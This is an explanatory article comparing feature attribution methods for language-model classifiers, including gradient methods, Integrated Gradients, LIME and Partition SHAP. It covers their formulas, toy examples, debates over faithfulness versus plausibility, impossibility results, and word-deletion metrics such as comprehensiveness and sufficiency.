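# Comparing feature attribution methods for language models by faithfulness and by their outputs

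## How attribution methods score words, and what is asked of the scores

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to one prediction. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. If a classifier labels a film review "positive", an attribution method returns one number for each token, and people take the highest-scoring tokens as the reasons for the label. Researchers use the scores to find faults in models and in training data. The methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained.

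Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose a method. One way to choose is to measure how well the scores reflect the model's decision process. Another is to study the scores themselves, including how much the methods agree, which words and positions they score highly, and how the scores compare with the words people highlight. In both cases it helps to know how each method calculates its scores, because the formulas differ in more ways than the methods' names suggest.

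### From tokens to a probability

Most of the comparisons use classifiers built on transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. The classifier uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (768 in DistilBERT, a small model common in this research). Layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

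Several attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and no tiny change turns "great" into "good". Gradients can therefore be computed only with respect to the embeddings, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*. This gives a gradient method hundreds of numbers for each token, which it has to reduce to one.

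Every method outputs an attribution profile, the sequence of scores it assigns to the tokens of one input. In their paper on *ferret*, a Python library for comparing attribution methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) printed six profiles for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" A sentiment classifier had given "positive" a probability of 0.92, although the remark is an insult. The scores below are for the class "positive".

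| Token | Vanilla Gradient | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradient | Integrated Gradient × Input | LIME | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| movie | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| for | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| great | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.24 | 0.35 |
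| nap | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.00 |
| ! | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Partition SHAP puts most of the weight on the two occurrences of "great". LIME gives both of them negative scores, as if they had counted against "positive", and Integrated Gradient × Input gives everything a negative score. These six methods are ferret's defaults, and *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares the same six.

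### Four methods that use gradients

Let F be the logit of the class in question, eᵢⱼ the j-th number in the embedding of token i, and Gᵢⱼ = ∂F/∂eᵢⱼ the gradient of F with respect to that number.

Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient at the input itself. A token scores high if a small nudge to its embedding would move the logit a lot. In ferret the score is

sᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|

Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the embedding value before adding up:

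sᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

Practitioners interpret linear models in a similar way, by inspecting each coefficient times the value of its feature. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point, but they object that the gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is zero, however much the feature did to bring the output to that level.

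Integrated Gradient, their remedy, brings in a baseline: an input that stands for the absence of information, such as all-zero embeddings. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input e and averages the gradient along the way:

Mᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ Gᵢⱼ(b + α(e − b)) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues then multiply this average by the distance travelled, eᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ. This factor gives the scores a property called completeness, which means that they add up to F(e) − F(b), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

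The naming in ferret is confusing here. Its Integrated Gradient × Input is the original method, with the factor included:

sᵢ = Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) Mᵢⱼ

The library's plain Integrated Gradient leaves the factor out, so that sᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness. Each score is instead the average effect of raising all the numbers in a token's embedding by the same small amount, a shift that has no clear meaning for a word. A poor result for "Integrated Gradient" in a study that used the library may therefore not apply to the published method.

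How a method combines hundreds of numbers into one score for a word also affects the ranking. For Vanilla Gradient, ferret calls a routine from another package, Captum, that returns absolute values by default, and then sums them. This sum, the L1 norm, is never negative. The other three gradient methods in ferret use a signed sum, in which positive and negative values cancel. Zhang and colleagues sum the squares.

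Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and one token has gradient (0.6, 0) while another has (0.4, 0.4). Summing absolute values ranks the second token higher, 0.8 to 0.6, but summing squares ranks the first higher, 0.36 to 0.32. If the second gradient were (0.4, −0.4), both of its totals would stay the same, but its signed sum would be 0. The library's README lists other ways of combining the numbers only as planned features.

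These details come from the current source code, but Kamp and colleagues used an older release, version 0.4.1, in 2023. The same formulas probably apply, since that release's documentation shows the same switch between plain and multiplied versions. The all-positive Vanilla Gradient column in the table also fits these formulas.

The scores in the Integrated Gradient × Input column add up to −1.00. (The library rescales each profile so that the absolute values sum to 1, which doesn't change the signs or order.) By completeness, a negative total means that "positive" scored lower for the sentence than for the baseline, unless the numerical integration was inaccurate. The baseline in ferret is a row of padding tokens, the filler used to make inputs the same length, between the usual start and end markers. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near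 zero. The model seems to have leaned towards "positive" on this baseline already, in which case every word in the sentence lowers the score from there.

### Two methods that hide words

LIME and Partition SHAP don't need access to the model's internals. They repeatedly hide some of the tokens and run the model on the rest.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single input. It draws random subsets of the words and records the model's output f(z) for each subset z, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. Then it looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

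Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the sampled subsets. The score of word i is wᵢ, and w₀ is a constant term that the formula in the original paper leaves out. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to subsets that resemble the full text, where D is the subset's distance from the full text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

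The version in ferret replaces hidden tokens with the model's mask token. By default, it squares the number of tokens in the input and draws that many samples, up to 5,000 samples. A 22-token input gets 484 samples out of about four million possible subsets. Scores from so few samples will vary somewhat from run to run.

Partition SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time to an empty input. Each token gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and since that change depends on what is already there, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders of arrival:

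sᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of tokens that came before token i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are visible. A sentence of n tokens has n! orders, more than three million for n = 10. Partition SHAP avoids most of the computation over these orders by sorting the tokens into a hierarchy of groups and computing the values group by group. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the tokens of each group are consecutive. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of computations grows with the square of the input length if the hierarchy is balanced, while it grows exponentially for an exact calculation with the package's older routines.

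In the library's current code, the gradient methods explain the logit, whereas LIME and Partition SHAP explain the probability after softmax. This difference can change the sign of a word's score. In a two-class model, if a word raises the logit for "positive" but raises the logit for "negative" more, the probability of "positive" falls. The gradient methods would then give the word a plus and LIME and Partition SHAP would give it a minus, and both would be correct.

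### A worked example with two words

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how correct calculations can disagree. Let the score for "positive" be

min(1, great + superb)

where each variable is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if it does not. Either word is enough to bring the score to 1, and the second adds nothing. The review contains both. The baseline contains neither.

At the input, the two variables add up to 2, well above the cap. A tiny change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so are their products with the input. Deleting a single word also leaves the score at 1, so a method that scores each word by the effect of removing it alone gives both words 0 too.

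Integrated Gradients starts from (0, 0) and raises both variables together. At a fraction α of the way, the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each variable is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 after it, so the average is 0.5. Each variable rises by 1, so the plain and multiplied versions agree here. The scores add up to 1, the full rise in output from baseline to input, as completeness requires.

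The Shapley value averages each word's credit over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "great" is added first, it gets 1 and "superb" gets 0. The credits are reversed in the other order, so each word scores 0.5. Partition SHAP gives the same scores, because with only two words there is nothing to group.

LIME fits a line to the scores of the four possible subsets of the words, which are 0 for no words and 1 for either word or both. With equal weights, the coefficient for "great" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Superb" also gets 0.5. The line fits poorly, because its predictions of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 each miss the actual score by 0.25.

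Equal weights are a simplification, because LIME gives more weight to subsets closer to the full text. If the full review has a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty one 0.25, both scores drop to 0.33. As the weight of the empty version shrinks towards zero, so do the scores, and LIME ends up agreeing with single-word deletion. Changing σ alone can therefore change which methods LIME agrees with.

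Each of these numbers can be right, depending on the purpose. Zero is right for someone who wants to know whether deleting "great" would change the verdict, and one half is right for someone who wants to divide the credit for the whole rise from an empty review to this one. Even methods that divide credit can give different results, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path and therefore determines the output. Shapley values split the change equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

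Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that every method of this kind involves choices, such as what counts as the absence of a feature, what to compare the input with and which path to follow, so no attribution method is free of assumptions. They consider the question of which method is correct when two disagree "usually ill-posed".

"Usually" is necessary there because methods can be right in different ways and still make plain errors. The toy formula ignores the word "film", so if it were added to the review, gradients, deletion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would all give it exactly 0. LIME would too, apart from sampling error. A method that ranked "film" first would be wrong on any of these readings, and errors like this are what a user most needs to find.

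### Top-k selections and rationales

Few people want to read every score, so tools usually highlight a few words. A top-k selection consists of the k tokens with the highest scores in an attribution profile. For "Great movie for a great nap!" and k = 1, Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input and LIME all select "nap", while plain Integrated Gradient selects "movie". Partition SHAP has a tie between the two occurrences of "great". Integrated Gradient × Input selects the first "Great", even though its score is −0.09, because every other token in the profile has a more negative score.

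Evaluators must also decide how to treat negative scores. Ranking by absolute value changes LIME's top word from "nap" to the second "great", which has a score of −0.24. Before evaluating a profile, Attanasio and colleagues discard tokens with negative scores, reasoning that these tokens pull the prediction away from the chosen label. For Integrated Gradient × Input on this sentence, that step removes every token.

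A rationale is a set of tokens marked as the reason for a label. The top-k tokens that a method selects can serve as one. Several datasets also include human rationales, which are words that annotators highlighted as reasons for the correct label. In the data that Kamp and colleagues used in 2023, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate in meaning, annotators marked four words per example on average.

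### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge a profile or a rationale by its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers usually measure it by overlap with human rationales.

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still look wrong to a person, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen examples right. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. No annotator would have marked those words as signs of atheism, but the classifier probably did rely on them. "Posting" occurred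 in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A method that highlighted "God" instead would have looked better but hidden this fault in the classifier.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) survey more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, and consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful the dangerous ones. They cite experiments on tasks such as credit and recidivism prediction in which a model relied on race or gender, and an unfaithful explanation could make the model look harmless. They also find that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

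Plausibility is easy to measure, given annotators. Faithfulness can't be measured the same way, because there is no record of the model's true reasons to check a profile against. A researcher can print every number that a network computes on its way to a prediction, but those numbers don't amount to one score per word. Even fully knowing a model's rule may not determine the scores, since the toy classifier's one-line rule is compatible with both 0 and 0.5.

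Suppose that a method gives "the" a higher score than "great" in a positive review. The model may really rely on "the", or the method may have failed to pick up the model's reliance on "great", and the scores would look the same either way. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) take up this question, which Lyu and colleagues had raised, in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2017 when they looked for a way to test their own method. One common test is to alter the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output falls, but the output may fall simply because the model has never seen an input altered in that way. They found no experiment that could show whether the altered data, the model or the attribution method was at fault, so they turned to mathematical requirements like completeness.

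Others have settled for indirect evidence from faithfulness metrics, which are computable scores meant to stand in for faithfulness. The best known are comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only the rationale is kept. Lyu and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to measure faithfulness and that results from different studies are often incompatible. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, accept that comparing faithfulness would be key to understanding why methods disagree. But they doubt that measuring it directly would give more than glimpses of the model's inner workings, and they start with the attribution profiles, which anyone can observe.

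## Arguments about whether faithfulness can be established at all

That doubt comes from an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and found no consistent definition behind them, but identified three assumptions on which the tests rested. They list these assumptions without endorsing them, and each one limits what a test can establish.

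### Three assumptions and their tests

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that gives different profiles for two models with identical predictions is unfaithful. The assumption also provides a test for explanations that make their own predictions, such as a short list of rules. If the rules' predictions differ from the model's, the rules are unfaithful. An attribution profile makes no predictions, so some researchers show people the input and the explanation and ask them to guess the model's prediction.

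The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its attribution profile changes a lot between two similar inputs with similar outputs. With images, a researcher can shift every pixel value slightly and compare the profiles. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such tests difficult to apply to text, because words can't change by a tiny amount. Adding the single word "not" to a review can reverse its meaning.

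The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that their contributions are independent. Researchers relying on it erase the highest-scoring words and expect the prediction to change, or erase the lowest-scoring words and expect it to stay the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency formalize these tests. The toy classifier min(1, great + superb) violates the assumption because the contribution of "great" depends on whether "superb" is present. If a method ranked "great" first in an input containing both words, erasing it alone would leave the output at 1. This would count against the method even though the model uses the word.

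All these tests can refute faithfulness more easily than they can prove it. One pair of similar inputs with clashing profiles is enough to refute it, but proving it would require checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Lyu and colleagues add that such requirements are at best necessary for faithfulness, never sufficient. A method that gave every word the same score in every text would never produce clashing profiles, but it would explain nothing. Lyu and colleagues still think each test a method passes justifies somewhat more confidence in it.

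### Why people can't be the judges

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement. Someone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful profile wouldn't need the profile. When people judge whether the highlighted words look like good reasons, they are judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They also exclude gold labels, the correct answers that people supply for a dataset. A method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels introduce ideas about what the model should do. The classifier wrongly called "Great movie for a great nap!" positive. If it relied on the two occurrences of "great", a faithful profile would highlight them, but an evaluator looking for signs of a negative review would give that profile a low score.

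They also do not accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that look more sensible, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

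Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will not match that reasoning for some inputs. Anyone who looks for counterexamples will keep finding them, which makes the search unproductive.

They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some groups of similar inputs but not others. They leave it to the field to develop a formal measure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give numbers instead of a yes or no, but those numbers are useful here only if they rise and fall with faithfulness.

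### Classifiers that give the same answers

A failed test counts against a method only if the assumption behind the test is true, and Lyu and colleagues reject the model assumption. Their counterexample is sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by quite different procedures, so it would be strange if they all had the same explanation.

This puts Lyu and colleagues at odds with Sundararajan and colleagues, who require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. The requirement makes sense if attributions divide the credit for an output among the inputs, but it makes less sense if they are supposed to describe the process inside the network. Integrated Gradients satisfies the requirement by design, so it would give two such networks the same attributions even if they worked very differently.

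Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of nearly equivalent classifiers. Both classifiers in a pair had the same design, training data and pretrained encoder (the large stack of layers that processes the tokens). They differed only in the random starting values of the small layers on top. Four encoders and four datasets, ranging from financial headlines to biographies, gave 16 pairs. The two classifiers in a pair made the same prediction for 88% to 98% of test inputs.

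For inputs that both classifiers labelled the same way, Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of the tokens from each profile and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both selections as a percentage of the number in either. Both classifiers labelled as positive a review that called a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Vanilla Gradient selected "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The selections share two of ten tokens, so their similarity is 20%. On another review, the two selections were identical.

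The table gives the averages over the 16 cases. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

A score of 56 is better than it sounds, because two selections of equal size with that score share about 72% of their tokens, and random selections would score only about 14. Still, if someone retrained the classifier from a different random start, a user who sees eight highlighted words could expect about two of them to change.

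Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the methods fail a test of implementation invariance. The requirement applies to networks with equal outputs for all inputs, but these classifiers gave different labels for up to 12% of the test data, and their probabilities may differ even where the labels match. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients would give the same profiles for two networks that computed exactly the same function of the embeddings. The different profiles therefore show that the classifiers compute different functions.

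It is harder to say whether that difference matters for any real text. Two networks could agree on every possible sentence and still disagree at points in the embedding space that lie between words. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at such points, so a changed profile may reflect either a change in how the network processes the review or behaviour that no review will ever trigger.

The comparison with an untrained classifier seems more damaging, because Vanilla Gradient's selections for a trained and an untrained classifier overlapped as much as its selections for two trained ones. But Zafar and colleagues had randomised only the top layers of the "untrained" classifier and kept the trained one's encoder, so the two shared most of their computation. They also replaced words in order of their scores until the prediction changed, which usually took fewer words than replacing them in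 random order, even for untrained classifiers. They counted this as another failure, but a faithful method should find the words that affect a network's output even when the network is untrained.

Similar instability occurs outside language. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart recordings, attributions from models with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the models performed well. Kamp and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat bias in attributions as depending jointly on the method, the type of model and the random seed.

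### What a profile can't reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from the profiles that complete and linear methods produce. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output of several baselines). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

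Suppose that a user wants to know whether a model has some property near the input, such as whether its output rises when one feature increases slightly. The user has to answer from the profile alone. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, then for any way of reading the profile,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly answering "yes" across all models with the property, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly answering "no" across all models without it. Tossing a coin and ignoring the profile gives a sum of ½ + ½ = 1, and reading the profile doesn't guarantee a higher one.

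The reason is that models with opposite behaviour can have the same profile. Take a single feature x with baseline 0 and input 1, and compare the functions

A(x) = x and B(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Functions A and B both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the score for x is 1 for both. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, A rises to 1.1 and B falls to 0.9. The score depends on the whole stretch from baseline to input, and B bends in the middle. Linearity extends the problem to models with more features, because adding functions of other features leaves the score for x at 1. The example requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about and a function that can bend at points away from the input, as neural networks easily can.

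The theorems limit what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both requirements, as Integrated Gradients does. They don't address whether two methods agree. Secondary accounts sometimes misstate this. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe the theorems as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

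The theorems also cover less than the paper's title suggests. Of ferret's six methods, only Integrated Gradient × Input and Partition SHAP are complete. Vanilla Gradient, which is not complete, gives the right direction of change for a small enough step but doesn't show how small the step has to be. The main results are for the worst case, so they don't imply that every trained classifier is as misleading as B. Bilodeau and colleagues supplement them with an average-case result and experiments. The theorems assume continuous inputs, though the paper includes a remark about discrete inputs that are rich enough.

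The example with A and B doesn't carry over directly to words, because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between. But words that act together cause a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both features are 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½, the same scores that the words got in the classifier min(1, great + superb). Deleting one word lowers the product from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the classifier's output, so the scores alone can't be used to predict the effect of a deletion. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related impossibility result, which shows that a single group of correlated features can make ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

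Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a complex attribution method. For example, someone who wants to know whether the model's verdict depends on the word "great" can delete it and check whether the verdict changes.

Feature attributions can be informative if the user already knows something about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out patterns of predictions on other inputs that were still possible given the observed prediction and what the user knew about the model. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough,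 such as a function with low gradients and curvature or a tree of limited depth.

Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data, not text, but users of a text classifier rarely know of comparable limits on its complexity. The researchers suggest giving users information about the model's robustness along with the explanation. They worry more about legal or safety-critical uses than about debugging, where a misleading profile may do little harm.

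### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear one in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the altered inputs that make up the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly the linear model fits. The table includes six of the eight.

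| Method | Altered inputs in the neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small random noise | Gradient |
| Gradient × Input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Random features removed, with more weight on versions close to the input | Output |
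| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with weights that yield Shapley values | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Output |

From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. This is because every linear model has an error of at least d at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

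For the classifier min(1, great + superb), for example, each pair of scores, together with a constant, predicts the output for every version of the review.

| Scores for the two words | Neither word | One word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (gradient, single deletion) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ (Integrated Gradients, Shapley) | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| ½ and ½, plus a constant of ¼ (LIME with equal weights) | ¼ | ¾ | 1¼ |

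The zeros give exact predictions as long as at least one word remains, but are off by 1 for the empty review. The Shapley scores are exact for the empty and full reviews and off by ½ for the one-word versions. LIME is off for every version, but by at most ¼, and no linear model has a smaller maximum error across all four. Which scores are most faithful therefore depends on which versions of the review one wants to predict.

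The choice of how to alter features also affects evaluations. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on data about life expectancy and home loans, altered the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how much the predictions changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient did best. A test that deletes words may therefore favour methods that also delete words, regardless of how useful those methods are for other purposes.

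If the model is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this to guide the choice of method, which should recover the model whenever the model is simple enough to recover. For continuous data, they recommend Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the input (ferret's plain version). That advice suits a feature such as income better than the numbers in a word's embedding. For binary data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion, but they consider no existing method suitable for discrete data in general. Their advice for text therefore depends on whether one treats a word as present or absent, or as one choice from a large vocabulary.

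### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices. The value function defines how a feature is made absent, for example by deleting a word, masking it or averaging over its likely replacements. The reference is the baseline, and the path runs from it to the input. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby. The conservation rule matters for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and keeps the total the same at every layer. None of the six methods in ferret uses such a rule.

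Changing one of these choices can change the scores. For x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the scores ½ and ½ if the reference is (0, 0), but 0 and 1 if the reference is (1, 0). In the second case x₁ has the same value in the reference and the input, so x₂ accounts for the whole change in output. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" because the two calculations measure different quantities and need not match. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices along with results.

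### Starting from the observable profiles

These arguments rule out a ranking of methods by faithfulness that holds for every model and purpose. They allow narrower comparisons, in which the evaluator specifies the model, the task and the kind of change to the input that matters. They also allow experiments in which researchers train a model to depend on particular words, because the researchers then know what the model relies on from how they built it, not from anyone's opinion of the attribution profile.

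Kamp and colleagues (2024) recommend first explaining disagreement between methods by looking at which kinds of words each one selects, which requires no faithfulness metric. If two methods select different kinds of words for the same model and the same sentences, the difference must come from the methods. But it remains unknown which selection, if either, reflects what the model relied on.

They do tentatively suggest that agreement could serve as a proxy for faithfulness. If most methods agree and one does not, the majority is more likely to be faithful, just as a finding is more likely to be correct when researchers confirm it by different means. But Kamp and colleagues warn that some methods may correlate by design. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to outputs for inputs with features removed and differ mainly in how they weight those inputs, so agreement between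 them is weak evidence. A method that disagrees with the rest may also be correctly measuring something different, as Vanilla Gradient is when it gives zeros for the classifier with "great" and "superb".

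## Tests that delete words and watch the prediction

The most common way to measure faithfulness directly is to delete the words that a method ranked highest and check how far the model's confidence falls. Most of the evidence from such tests dates from before 2025 and concerns classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which have a few hundred million parameters at most. The measured results are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the arguments about the test still apply.

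### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model keeps most of its confidence with the rationale alone. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing some of its input.

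The earlier classifier, min(1, great + superb), gives a score of 1 to a review that contains both words. If the rationale is "great", deleting it leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst value possible for this classifier. Keeping only "great" also gives a score of 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best value possible. The rationale {great, superb} does well on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. If the review also contains "film", which the classifier ignores, the rationale "film" has a comprehensiveness of 0 too. Comprehensiveness alone therefore can't distinguish a word the model uses from one it ignores if another word in the review has the same effect as the used word.

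Both formulas need a rationale of fixed length. For attribution profiles, DeYoung and colleagues first set the length to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also average over several lengths, which gives the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(B + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴮ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

Here rₖ contains the highest-scoring tokens up to the k-th cut-off, and r₀ is empty. The B = 5 cut-offs are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The sufficiency version keeps rₖ instead of removing it. Other studies remove one token at a time until all N are gone, then average the N drops in the prediction.

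The version that deletes one word at a time does detect the mistake about "film". If a method ranks "great" and "superb" above "film", the total falls from the original prediction after each deletion are 0, 1 and 1, so the AOPC is ⅔. If the method ranks "film" first or second, the falls are 0, 0 and 1, and the AOPC is ⅓.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the averaged metrics to classifiers that combine BERT with a recurrent network. The table gives their results for film reviews and for judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. "Attention" uses the weights a network uses to mix information from different tokens, and "random" assigns random scores.

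| Scores from | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

LIME came first in every column, and attention did worse than random scores in one. But LIME, like the test, works by hiding words, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that this may give it an advantage. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

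### Sentences the model has never seen

The main objection is that deleting words creates out-of-distribution inputs, so confidence may fall because the sentence is damaged and not because important words are missing. Sundararajan and colleagues had already run into this problem. When a classifier is trained on whole reviews, few of its training examples resemble "movie for a nap!", and even fewer are missing half their words. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this argument about image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

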